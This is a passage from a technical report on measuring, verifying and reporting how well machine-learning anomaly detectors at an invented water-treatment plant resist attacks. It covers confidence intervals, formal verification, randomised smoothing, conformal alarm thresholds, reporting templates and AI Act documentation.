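where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from n. An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out the values of p that would make the result surprising. For 54 catches in 60, the lower limit is the p at which 54 or more catches would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the p at which 54 or fewer would have that probability.

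| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 54 of 60 attacks that ignore the detector | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 22 of 40 adaptive attacks | 55% | 38% to 71% |
| 1 of 10 day-long overdoses | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. If many teams repeated the test and each used this method, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

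A claim that the detection rate is at least some value needs only a lower limit, so the provider can assign the whole 5% risk of error to that limit. The lower limit is then 81% for the 54 catches, which supports a claim of at least 80%. For the 22 catches it is about 41%, far below the 70% claimed against Attacker A. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the detector would have had to catch 34 of the 40. Without the confidence requirement, 28 would have been enough.

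### Why thousands of samples are not thousands of trials

A provider could make the interval look much narrower by counting samples instead of attacks. Suppose testers stage 40 one-hour attacks, and the detector flags every sample in 22 of them and none in the other 18. Each hour contains 120 samples, so the detector has flagged 2,640 of 4,800 samples, and the binomial formula gives an interval of 53.6% to 56.4%. But the testers staged only 40 attacks, and once they know whether the detector flagged the first sample of an attack, the other 119 add no information.

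In practice, samples from the same attack are usually similar but not identical. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials:

effective number = total samples / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of samples per episode and ρ is the correlation between detection results within an episode. For the 4,800 samples, the effective number is 40 if ρ is 1, about 79 if ρ is 0.5, and about 372 if ρ is 0.1. A small test gives only a rough estimate of ρ, so it is safer to count episodes.

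Counting samples also gives long attacks too much weight. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on recordings of 41 attacks on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. One attack accounted for more than 40% of the attacked samples. A simple neural network reached an F1 score of 0.72 while detecting only five attacks. The researchers' own detector, with a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, detected 20 attacks but had an F1 score of 0.03. If the 41 attacks are treated as independent trials, 20 detections give an interval of 33% to 65% for the detection rate.

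Episodes can depend on each other too. If testers run one attack script ten times on the same quiet afternoon, they learn little more than they would from one run. They should vary the starting time, the plant's operating conditions and the details of the attack.

### When the detector misses nothing

A test with no misses does not show that the miss probability is zero. If the detector misses each episode with probability q, the chance that it catches all n independent episodes is (1 − q)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below q, the provider needs enough episodes to make that chance 5% or less:

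(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 10%, this gives 28.4, so the provider needs 29 episodes. For q = 1%, it needs 299. A quick approximation is that n episodes without a miss support a miss probability below about 3/n. Each miss raises the number required:

| Misses in the test | Episodes needed to claim below 10% | Episodes needed to claim below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
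| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

At four episodes a day, 299 episodes would take about 75 days, so a provider might make a weaker claim and rely on other protections for the rest.

The provider has to fix the number of episodes in advance and report every attempt. A detector that misses 10% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing a 29-episode test. If the developer retrains it after each failure without improving it, it has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

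### Attackers do not choose at random

These bounds apply to attacks drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. Suppose there are 1,000 possible versions of an attack, 50 of which always evade the detector and the rest never do. The true miss probability for a randomly chosen version is 5%, and a test with 29 random episodes would have a 23% chance of containing no misses. A claim that the miss probability is below 10% would be correct, but an attacker who found one of the 50 versions could evade the detector every time.

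Certification bodies use similar statistics for AI in general. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit method from TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company. The method requires a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain. A water plant could come close to such a test for normal operation by sampling its records, but it has no comparable way to sample future attackers.

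The same limit applies to the statistical methods in the draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029. ISO/IEC (2025) tells assessors to set the critical failure probability before testing, but calls such methods "not sound", meaning that they cannot guarantee that there are no failures.

A skilled search for the worst case tests a detector against an adaptive attacker better than random sampling does, but it doesn't produce a probability. If testers fail to evade the detector in 299 attempts, each informed by the last, the 1% bound does not apply because the attempts are not independent draws. The provider should report the search separately from any random sample.

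### Training runs and the best of several detectors

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a neural network's training, such as its starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce detectors with similar accuracy but very different robustness.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The researchers then measured how many of 100 images each network provably classified the same way under small changes to the image. At one size of change, the average was 54.3% and the standard deviation was 28.9 points. On images of the surface of Mars, the spread in proven robustness was at most 11.8 points, far larger than the 0.198 points for accuracy.

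These figures come from image classifiers, so they are not estimates for plant detectors. They are still a good reason for a provider to train several versions and report the spread in their results, particularly if the plant will retrain the detector later. The draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029 also suggests retraining on random resamples of the data and measuring how much performance varies.

Le and Cao object to picking the seed with the best result because that amounts to tuning on the test data. But a plant installs only one model, and its provider can reasonably choose the best one if it then tests that model on new attacks. The model's advantage may not carry over to new data. Le and Cao split their images into two halves and compared each network's results on them. The lowest correlation between halves was 0.97 for the digits and 0.31 for Mars, so a seed that did well on the first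 half of the Mars images was often ordinary on the second.

The same problem affects a buyer who compares products. Suppose ten detectors each have a true detection rate of 55%, and each is tested on a separate set of 40 attacks. On average, the best result would be about 27 catches, or 67%, even though all ten are equally good. Testing the winner on 40 new attacks would remove this bias.

If new attacks are too expensive, the buyer can divide the 5% risk of error by the number of detectors. With ten detectors, each claim then needs 99.5% confidence, and showing that a detector's miss probability is below 10% takes 51 episodes without a miss instead of 29. A provider that reports separate intervals for several kinds of attack should make the same correction if it wants all the intervals to hold at once.

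### Formal verification

A proof can cover every attack in a defined set. For example, the two-channel detector from the start of the report has a threshold of 0.5, and its score is half the squared difference between pump speed and flow. Suppose the pump runs at 4.0 and an attacker can falsify only the flow, within a normal range of −2 to 2. The lowest score the attacker can get is (4 − 2)² / 2 = 2.0, by setting the flow to 2. This is still above the threshold, so the detector catches all these attacks. An attacker who can falsify both readings can bring the score down to 0, as before, which is a counterexample.

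According to ISO/IEC (2023), applying the methods in Part 2 of the 24029 series to a neural network produces a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Most users verify local properties, which concern changes to one input. A local proof for one overdose does not extend to another, so the provider has to report how many starting inputs it checked and how it chose them.

Many tools calculate all the outputs that a set of inputs could produce. NNV3, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present as a general verification tool, represents the inputs as a "star set":

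x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, subject to Pα ≤ q

Here c is the original input, each v is a direction in which the input can change, and the inequalities limit the amounts of change α. For the water plant, c could be the readings during an overdose, and the directions could be the five channels that Attacker A can falsify. The inequalities could keep each false reading within its normal range and impose simple physical relations between channels. If the lowest possible score is above the threshold, no attack in the set can evade the detector.

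Exact methods can require a lot of computation because of the network's nonlinear units. A common type, ReLU, outputs zero for negative values and passes positive values through. If a set contains inputs on both sides of zero, an exact method has to split it. Thirty such units can produce up to 2³⁰ cases, or more than a billion. Approximate methods avoid this by using a larger set that is easier to calculate, but they may fail to prove something that is true.

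In one test by Tumlin and colleagues, NNV3 proved that a digit classifier's answers would stay the same under small changes to the weights in one layer for 69 of 100 images, while an older method proved this for 13. The remaining images were undecided. NNV3 also handles time-series inputs of varying length, a problem that *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) addressed earlier, and includes a benchmark for malware detectors. These features make it relevant to anomaly detectors, but the digit results do not show how large a plant detector it could verify.

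Verification is easiest to use before installation because it can be slow. Le and Cao allowed up to five minutes per input, and at that rate, checking one day's 2,880 decisions could take ten days. Verification software can also make errors. Le and Cao cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors in which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. To reduce this risk, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code has been formally verified.

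### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large to analyse exactly. It scores many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and uses a summary of the scores to decide whether to raise an alarm. A small change to the input can alter that summary only by a limited amount.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, applied this to anomaly detectors. Their detector scores 1,000 noisy copies of a stretch of readings and uses the median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker changes the readings by at most r, the new median cannot be lower than the percentile

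Φ(−r/σ)

of the original scores, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ and r both at 0.5, this is the 16th percentile. So if at least 84% of the noisy copies would trigger an alarm, no change of that size can prevent one. Because the method estimates the percentile from samples, the guarantee has a small chance of error, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.1%.

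A total change of 0.5 is very small for a plant. If an attacker changed all 250 readings equally, across five channels and 50 samples, each reading could move by only about 0.03 of its channel's standard deviation, which is less than many ordinary fluctuations.

Liu and colleagues state their guarantee in dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, which allows small shifts in time before comparing two recordings. This suits time series better than comparing readings one by one. But their proof shows that every recording within the guaranteed DTW distance is also within r, so the DTW guarantee covers only changes that the ordinary guarantee for the same smoothed detector already covers. If readings fluctuate too much from one sample to the next, the guaranteed DTW distance is zero.

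On a water dataset, one smoothed detector had a guaranteed distance above zero for 99.46% of test inputs, and the average distance was 0.189. The lowest share across all detectors and datasets was 10.56%. These shares include wrong decisions, because a guarantee that the output will not change also applies to a missed anomaly. On credit-card data, one detector had guarantees for 99.86% of inputs, but its F1 score was 0.003. A provider should therefore report the share of attacks that the detector catches and is guaranteed to keep catching.

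More noise can increase the guaranteed distance, but it can also hide the anomaly, as *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) notes for industrial detectors. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, doubling the noise from 1.0 to 2.0 raised the share of inputs with a guarantee from 83% to 95% but cut the F1 score from 0.67 to 0.32, even with point adjustment. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. The water plant would have to score 1,000 copies every 30 seconds, which is feasible for a small model but may be difficult for a large one.

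### Replayed and coordinated readings

A proof about small changes does not cover a replay attack. Replacing a pump speed of 4.0 with a replayed value of 0 changes that reading alone by eight times the total change of 0.5 in the smoothing example.

Permitting a larger change would not solve the problem. Suppose the replayed readings exactly match an earlier period that the detector correctly accepted as normal. If the detector uses only those readings, it must give them the same score, so nobody can prove that it will raise an alarm. A robustness guarantee for the replayed readings would even ensure that small further changes do not trigger one. The plant needs information the attacker cannot copy, such as authenticated timestamps or a measurement from a separate system.

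Coordinated falsification of a few channels is a better target for formal verification, because the provider can define the set of inputs by what the attacker can reach instead of by the size of the change. Verification may well find a counterexample, but that would show the plant's operators which channels they most need to protect.

### Conformal control of false alarms

Conformal methods provide a guarantee about false alarms. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, they can limit the probability of a false positive to a chosen level α regardless of which model produces the anomaly scores. The provider first scores n normal samples that it did not use for training. For each new sample, it calculates

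p-value = (1 + number of those scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if the p-value is at most α. If the new sample is normal and comparable to the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among them, so a p-value this low has a probability of at most α.

With n normal samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 samples. The water plant collects that many in 8 hours 20 minutes, but a single shift would not represent every season and operating mode. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of normal samples. With exactly 999 independent samples, the true false-positive rate has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the budget, and more samples would reduce that risk.

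The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the normal samples, old and new, carries no information. Plant readings often break this assumption because neighbouring samples are similar and equipment changes with age. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes weighting past scores differently to cope with such changes. An attacker who corrupts the normal samples can also break the assumption and raise the threshold.

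Koistinen and colleagues used a conformal threshold for the detector that caught 20 of the 41 attacks on the research plant. The threshold applied to sudden increases in the anomaly score and kept the false-positive rate at the chosen 0.1%. In 15 of the 20 detections, the alarm pointed to the attacked component or one directly affected, so some of the other five may have been luck. Six days of normal data were not enough to guarantee a lower false-positive rate. The researchers cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for industry, and meeting that standard would require a rate about a thousand times lower.

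On normal data from two years later, the false-positive rate rose to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour. Recalibrating the threshold on the newer data brought the rate back under control for 2019 recordings, but the detector no longer caught attacks effectively, and plant operators who monitored only the false-positive rate would not have noticed.

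## Writing the robustness report

A robustness report sets out the claim, the tests, the results and their limits for people who did not run the tests, such as the operator who buys the detector or the authority that investigates an accident. It should make it hard for them to mistake a poor detector for a good one. The recalibrated detector of Koistinen and colleagues, for example, would have looked good in a report that gave only its false-positive rate.

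### The fields of the report

Readers need to know what the provider claimed, and against which attacker, before they see any results. The fields below follow that order.

1. **Version and configuration.** Name the model, the threshold and any rule that delays an alarm. Without these, readers may assume that the results apply to whatever the plant is running today. A version number may not be enough, because an engineer can change the threshold and leave the number alone. A hash is safer. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. Blakely recorded fingerprints of the data behind each result, so that a result from outdated data would show up.
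2. **Use and operating domain.** Describe what the alarm protects, what it triggers and the conditions in which the claim holds. This stops readers from applying results from normal running to a start-up, or results from one plant to another.
3. **Claim.** Give each claim with its pass mark, the date on which the provider set it, and whether the results support it. A reader who sees only results cannot tell whether the provider chose the pass mark afterwards.
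4. **Attacker model.** Readers tend to take "attacks" to mean attacks by anyone, so state what the attacker knows, sees and can change, and what enforces each limit. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide compliance checks into tests, which measure how a system behaves, and controls, which are safeguards in how people build and run it. The assumption that an attacker cannot alter the training data usually depends on a control, such as restricted logins, and the report should name it.
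5. **Data and splits.** Give the periods for training, setting the threshold and testing, the gaps between them, and anything the provider removed. Otherwise, readers may mistake performance on familiar data for performance on new data. Removals matter because a provider can lower the false-positive rate by deleting awkward days.
6. **Alarm budget.** Give the budget, the false-positive rate in the test, and the number and length of separate alarms. Without them, a high detection rate may only mean that the detector raises alarms constantly. The detection rate should also come from a threshold that someone could set. Blakely points out that a ROC curve is really a staircase, although plotting software joins its corners with sloping lines. A point partway along such a line describes a detector that no threshold can produce, so Blakely reads the detection rate at the last corner within the budget.
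7. **Results for each attack.** Give counts for every kind of attack, starting with the worst. A reader who sees only an average may miss an attack that nearly always succeeds.
8. **Failed attacks and effort.** List the attacks that the detector caught and the methods that the testers abandoned, with the time and queries they used. Readers need this to judge whether the detector is strong or the testers stopped early.
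9. **Uncertainty.** Give the interval, what counted as one trial, and which attacks the interval covers. NIST's *New Report*, on statistics for AI benchmarks, warns that common ways of reporting results can conflate different notions of performance. For example, a reader might take "55%" as the share of real attacks that the detector would stop, when it is the share of 40 staged ones.
10. **Simple baselines.** Run the same attacks against something cheap, such as the plant's limit alarms. Otherwise, readers will credit the detector with attacks that the plant would have caught anyway.
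11. **Attacks not tested.** List them with reasons, because readers easily assume that a detector can handle an attack nobody mentions. Blakely, for example, kept the two attacks that could not run on the simulator in the results table and left their simulator entries blank.
12. **Testers and their independence.** State who employs the testers, who chose the attacks, and whether the developers saw them beforehand. "Security-tested" sounds like an outside check even when the developers did the testing themselves.
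13. **End of validity.** List the changes that would make the results out of date, and give a final expiry date. Readers may otherwise rely on a report about a detector that no longer exists.

### A complete report for the water plant

Everything in this report is invented, including details not in the earlier examples. The testers first searched for attacks on a copy of the detector. They then finalized four adaptive attack programs and staged each one ten times.

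| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 3.2, with one fixed threshold. An alarm starts at the first sample above it. The model does not retrain. The test log holds hashes of the model and settings. |
| Use and operating domain | Reads 50 channels every 30 seconds at one drinking-water plant, alerts operators and can stop the dosing pump. Covers river water, flow at 40–100% of capacity and all channels reporting. Excludes start-up and filter maintenance. |
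| Claims, set on 3 November before testing | Claim 1: catches at least 80% of attack episodes that ignore the detector. **Supported.** Claim 2: catches at least 70% of episodes by Attacker A. **Not supported.** Both require 95% confidence and at most 0.1% false positives. |
| Attacker model | Attacker A wants to raise the dose to twice the safe limit. A knows the process, model, threshold and training data, sees all channels, and can query a copy without limit. A can falsify five channels: chemical concentration, pump speed, dosing flow, line pressure and tank level. False readings must stay within normal ranges and rates of change and pass the controller's checks. A cannot send commands or change the model, its training data or its source code. Restricted logins and a separate control network enforce these limits. For claim 1, attackers have the same access but ignore the detector. |
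| Data and splits | Training: January to August. Threshold: September and October. False-positive test: November and December, after a one-day gap and without two days of filter maintenance. Testers staged all attacks on a real controller connected to a simulated dosing line. |
| Alarm budget | 0.1%. In the test, the detector flagged 150 of 167,040 normal samples (0.09%), in 41 separate alarms. The longest lasted nine minutes. |
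| Results, in episodes caught before the water reached a customer | **Worst case: 1 of 10 overdoses that built up over a day.** Other attacks by A: 5 of 10 that built up over an hour, 7 of 10 that began during flow changes, 9 of 10 sudden overdoses. Total for A: 22 of 40. Attacks that ignored the detector: 15 of 20 with replayed readings, 19 of 20 with frozen readings, 20 of 20 with only the concentration reading falsified. Total: 54 of 60. |
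| Failed attacks and effort | Three testers searched for 15 working days and made about 9,000 queries. The detector caught 22 of the 40 adaptive episodes they then staged. They abandoned two methods that never worked on the copy. They found the day-long overdose on day 14, so a longer search might well find worse attacks. |
| Uncertainty | Exact 95% intervals, with each episode as one trial: 79–96% for 54 of 60, 38–71% for 22 of 40, and 0.3–45% for 1 of 10. One-sided lower limits for the claims: 81% and 41%. Starting times were random. The intervals cover only these kinds of attack, in these proportions. |
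| Simple baselines | The plant's limit alarms caught 21 of the 60 attacks that ignored the detector and none of the 40 adaptive ones. |
| Attacks not tested | Provoked false alarms, real commands to the pump, more than five false channels, and malicious code from a supplier. The testers ran out of time for the first and the attacker model excludes the rest. Nobody tested faulty sensors either. |
| Testers and their independence | Three members of the provider's security team, who chose the attacks and had not built the detector. The developers did not see the attacks before freezing version 3.2. No outside party repeated the tests. |
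| End of validity | Any change to the model, threshold, alarm rule, channels, controller program or water source. Also if false positives exceed 0.1% over three months. Twelve months after testing at the latest. |

The testers kept the search separate because its attempts were not independent trials. Once they had fixed the four programs, only the starting time and the plant's conditions varied, so they could reasonably report an interval. The interval describes how often those four programs succeed, and a different program could succeed more often.

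If the provider replaced claim 2 with a claim of 40%, which the lower limit of 41% appears to support, it would be choosing a pass mark to fit the results. It could instead set 40% as the pass mark for a new test with new episodes, and report both tests.

### What "90% detection" leaves out

The provider could truthfully advertise version 3.2 with "90% detection", since 54 of 60 is 90%. Providers could also make that claim for detectors that don't deserve it. A detector that flagged 90% of all samples at random would catch about 90% of attacked samples, but it would also raise about 2,600 false alarms a day. Another might have caught nine of ten copies of one easy attack, a result consistent with a true detection rate as low as 56%.

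A reader of the advertisement cannot tell these detectors apart, because it does not specify whether samples or episodes were counted, the number of trials, the false-positive rate or the attacker. It also omits that the same detector caught 55% of the 40 adaptive episodes.

An operator who relied on the advertisement might stop the hourly hand tests of the water, which are probably the best protection against an overdose that builds up over a day.

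A provider with room for only one sentence could write: "With about five false alarms a week, version 3.2 caught 54 of 60 staged attacks that were not designed to evade it and 22 of 40 that were, including only 1 of the 10 attacks of the hardest kind."

### Existing templates

Providers can use an existing format. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Developers of many kinds of AI have adopted them. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) object in *Industrial AI Robustness Card* that such templates generally focus on what to document and give little guidance on how to measure it.

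Their own card is the closest existing template for a plant detector, because they designed it for industrial time series. It has sections on general information, intended use, data, evaluation and limitations. It also includes a procedure for producing the evidence. Developers split the data by time, leave gaps between the periods, and describe the operating domain, for example as an acceptable range for each sensor. They then test the model under realistic stresses, such as sensor faults of increasing severity, and plot how performance declines.

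The water plant could use this procedure to fill the most obvious gap in its report. Its testers could make the flow meter drift by 1%, 2% and 5%, and record the false-positive rate and the detection rate at each level.

The card deliberately leaves out what Windmann and colleagues call "artificial adversarial attacks". They argue that tiny changes designed to fool a model rarely occur in practice, and that testing with them often doesn't show which real disturbances the model can tolerate. This objection is reasonable for attacks borrowed from image classification, but it doesn't apply to a replay attack or a day-long overdose, which involve large changes that a person with access to the plant could make. The card for a security detector therefore needs extra fields for the attacker model, the results of each attack, and the testers' effort.

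The card for an anomaly detector also needs an alarm budget. Windmann and colleagues tried the card on a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation. Their example needed no budget because the model outputs a quantity and raises no alarms. Their experience suggests that most of the work is organising the data and test scenarios at the start, after which software can generate the card automatically. Producing a new card after a retest would then take much less work.

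NIST published a more general template in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers datasets and models of any type, including predictive ones. NIST intends to submit the final version as a proposal for an international standard. The draft's suggested fields include robustness under changed conditions and attack, the reliability of results, and evaluation by third parties, but all three are optional. The basic model template requires only a field that identifies the model, so a provider could conform to it without mentioning robustness.

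In the draft, Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, excluding components that process its output. This definition probably excludes the alarm threshold and almost certainly excludes a rule that delays alarms. Two detectors with the same model could therefore have the same documentation even if one had a threshold so high that it missed most attacks.

The draft provides a solution to both problems by letting anyone write a "profile" that adapts the template to a particular use, adds fields and makes optional ones compulsory. An association of water companies could write an anomaly-detector profile that requires a threshold, an alarm budget, an attacker model and results for each attack.

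*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Much of it covers matters that do not arise with a plant detector, such as how people grade a model's written answers. But few detector reports would meet its criterion that developers state which results would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

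A model may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because the testers did not prompt it well, which makes it look safer than it is. Weak attacks similarly make a detector look more robust than it is. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to describe how they drew out the model's abilities. The equivalent for a detector is a record of what the attackers tried.

The table compares the templates on the fields where they differ most from what a security detector needs.

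| Field | Windmann and colleagues | Amironesei and Dunietz | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark set in advance | Ideally | No field | Yes, as results that would settle the question |
| Attacker model | No | No separate field | Yes, as a threat model |
| Alarm budget | No | No | No |
| Results under attack | No, only under stress tests | Optional | No, only benchmark results |
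| Testers' effort | No | No | Partly, as prompting and other techniques |
| Uncertainty of the test result | No, only of the model's predictions | Optional | Yes, with the number of runs |
| Simple baseline | No, only normal data and earlier versions | No | Yes, human performance or an alternative |

For the uncertainty row, Windmann and colleagues ask whether a model's stated confidence in each prediction is justified. This doesn't cover how precisely the detection rate was measured, so a detector could do well on this row even if its detection rate was based on only ten attacks.

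Other recent guidance is less useful for a robustness report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* concerns language models, and the international guidance on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026) excludes adversarial testing. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework covers statistical machine-learning models, but it is not a reporting template.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. The same is true of the thirteen fields. A provider could fill them all in honestly for a test with three weak attacks, but a careful reader could at least see that the test was weak.

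### Matching the fields to Annex IV and prEN 18282

A provider of a high-risk detector can reuse most of the report in its technical documentation. The table shows where each field fits in Annex IV of the AI Act and under the clause 12 headings in CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard. The last column is provisional because it relies on draft headings.

| Fields | AI Act, Annex IV | prEN 18282, clause 12 |
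|---|---|---|
| Version; use and operating domain | Point 1, general description; point 3, capabilities and limitations | 12.2, relevant circumstances |
| Claim; alarm budget | Point 2(g), metrics; point 4, why they suit the system | 12.6, technical measures and testing |
| Attacker model | Point 2(h), cybersecurity measures; point 5, risk management | 12.4, threats; 12.5, cybersecurity risks |
| Data and splits | Points 2(d) and 2(g), training and test data | 12.6 |
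| Results; failed attacks; uncertainty | Point 2(g), test logs and signed reports | 12.3, vulnerabilities; 12.6 |
| Attacks not tested | Point 3, limitations and foreseeable risks | 12.5 |
| End of validity | Points 2(f) and 6, changes; point 9, monitoring after sale | No close match; clause 11.2 covers life cycle triggers |
| Simple baselines; independence | No explicit requirement | No heading |
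| Summary for the operator | Point 1(h), instructions for use | 12.7, instructions for use |

The fields without an explicit requirement are still worth including. For example, Annex IV requires the responsible people to sign the test reports, but those people could be the developers. An assessor who knows that the developers tested their own system will look more closely at how they chose their attacks.

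Windmann and colleagues match their evaluation section to Article 15(1) to (4). They omit Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, which is consistent with their decision to leave out attacks. The extra security fields supply evidence for Article 15(5). A provider who uses the card should also check its legal references. It cites Annex IX for limitations, but that annex concerns the registration of tests in real-world conditions, and point 3 of Annex IV is a better match.

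Windmann and colleagues say that the card is not enough by itself for a high-risk system, partly because it describes the model and not the complete installation. The water plant's report covers more, including the threshold and the pump, but it still needs other documents, such as the hazard analysis and the risk file, which cover why an overdose matters and what else would stop it.

Buscemi and colleagues list suitable checks for each part of the AI Act. For robustness to attacks, the only check they list is red teaming, which they describe as examining whether adversarial testing takes place. An assessor who read that literally could mark this check as met after seeing a single weak attack. The fields for results and effort let the assessor also ask whether the testers were competent.

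### What to withhold

The full report on version 3.2 would help an attacker because it lists five channels to falsify and a kind of overdose that usually works. But a provider that kept the bad results secret would leave operators unprotected against that kind of overdose.

Amironesei and Dunietz recognise that evaluation results can help both users and attackers, and they leave the provider to decide how to balance the two. A good starting point is to publish how often attacks succeeded and withhold how to carry them out. The operator needs more detail than the public does, because staff can watch for a slow rise in the dose only if they know about it.

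| Detail | Public summary | Operator's version | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for each attacker, with the false-positive rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Detection rate only | Detection rate and warning signs | Complete method |
| Channels that Attacker A can falsify | Number only | Names | Names |
| Attacks not tested | Broad categories | Broad categories | Details and reasons |
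| Attack programs and query logs | No | No | Yes |

Withholding the method does not improve the detector. The detector made its 22 catches in 40 against an attacker assumed to have the model and its threshold, so the result would be no worse if both leaked. Withholding the method only reduces the number of people who could carry out such an attack. That helps at a water plant, but the provider should not claim a higher detection rate because of it.

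A vendor allowed to withhold sensitive information could abuse the permission by calling every embarrassing result sensitive. The profiles in NIST's draft offer some protection, because they can specify when a provider should or must leave information out. A profile for water-plant detectors, written before the tests by someone other than the vendor, could allow vendors to withhold channel names and attack programs but forbid them to withhold detection rates, the number of trials or the existence of a failed claim.

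As another safeguard, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers who leave sensitive details out of a public report give them to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. They propose government AI safety institutes for this role, though a water company might ask a testing laboratory or its national cybersecurity agency. A useful statement would confirm not only that the third party has reviewed the full report, but also that the public figures match it, that the summary includes the worst result, and that the reviewer agrees with the reasons for each omission.

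### Keeping the versions consistent

Separate versions of a report tend to become inconsistent. Someone corrects a figure in the full report but forgets the public one, or a marketing department changes "55% of attacks" to "most attacks". The simplest precaution is to keep the results in one file and have software generate each version from it. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend dividing documentation into components so that an author can shorten or remove one without affecting the others. Each of the thirteen fields could be a component with public, operator and full versions.

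The provider should keep all thirteen headings in the public summary and write "withheld" where necessary. Readers might never notice that a heading had been dropped, but if they see "withheld" they can ask for the missing information.

Each version also needs an identifier. The default profiles in NIST's draft require one for the document, separate from the model's version number, because a provider may correct a document without changing the model. The water plant's public summary could give the full report's identifier and hash. Readers can't learn anything useful about a long report's contents from its hash, but an authority that later receives the full report can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the file since publication. Even correcting a spelling mistake would change the hash, so every correction needs a new identifier and a new public summary.

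Before release, someone who did not write either version should compare every number in the summary with the full report. For version 3.2, the invented summary might read:

> **Report R1** covers version 3.2 of the detector, tested at one drinking-water plant that uses river water. The results are not valid for start-up or filter maintenance. The detector wrongly flagged 0.09% of normal samples, within the 0.1% allowed. It caught 54 of 60 staged attacks that ignored the detector (95% interval 79–96%) and 22 of 40 by attackers who knew it and could falsify five channels (38–71%). The results do not support the provider's claim that it catches at least 70% of attacks by those who know it. It caught 1 of 10 attacks of the kind it detected least well. Limit alarms alone caught 21 of the 60 and none of the 40. The tests did not cover faulty sensors, provoked false alarms, real commands, more than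 five false channels or supplier attacks. The provider's own security team carried out the tests over a 15-day search and 100 staged episodes. The operator's version of this report gives the data periods. The attack methods are withheld. The report expires after 12 months, or earlier if the detector or plant changes.

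## Deciding what the evidence supports

According to Report R1, version 3.2 of the invented detector failed its main security claim. Whether the plant may still use the detector, and for what, depends on the rest of the plant. An assurance case is a common way to set out the argument for a particular use.

### From a claim about the plant to a test result

An assurance case starts with a claim about the plant, such as "no customer receives water with an unsafe chemical dose", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. If an assumption is false, the claims that rest on it are unsupported, even if every test result is correct.

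AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of the case that concerns a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

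1. **Scoping.** Engineers take safety requirements from the hazard analysis and assign some of them to the component, whatever technology it uses.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Developers record why they chose the model and its settings, and test candidate models.
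5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces tests on data that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the installed model still meets the requirements, and monitor it in use.

The second stage connects the plant to the detector. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, a self-driving car has to stop at stop signs. They use the number of signs it could acceptably miss, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

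The water plant can do the same with time. Suppose overdosed water takes two hours to reach the first customer, and operators need 20 minutes to check an alarm and close the outlet. The detector then has to raise an alarm within 100 minutes of the dose becoming unsafe.

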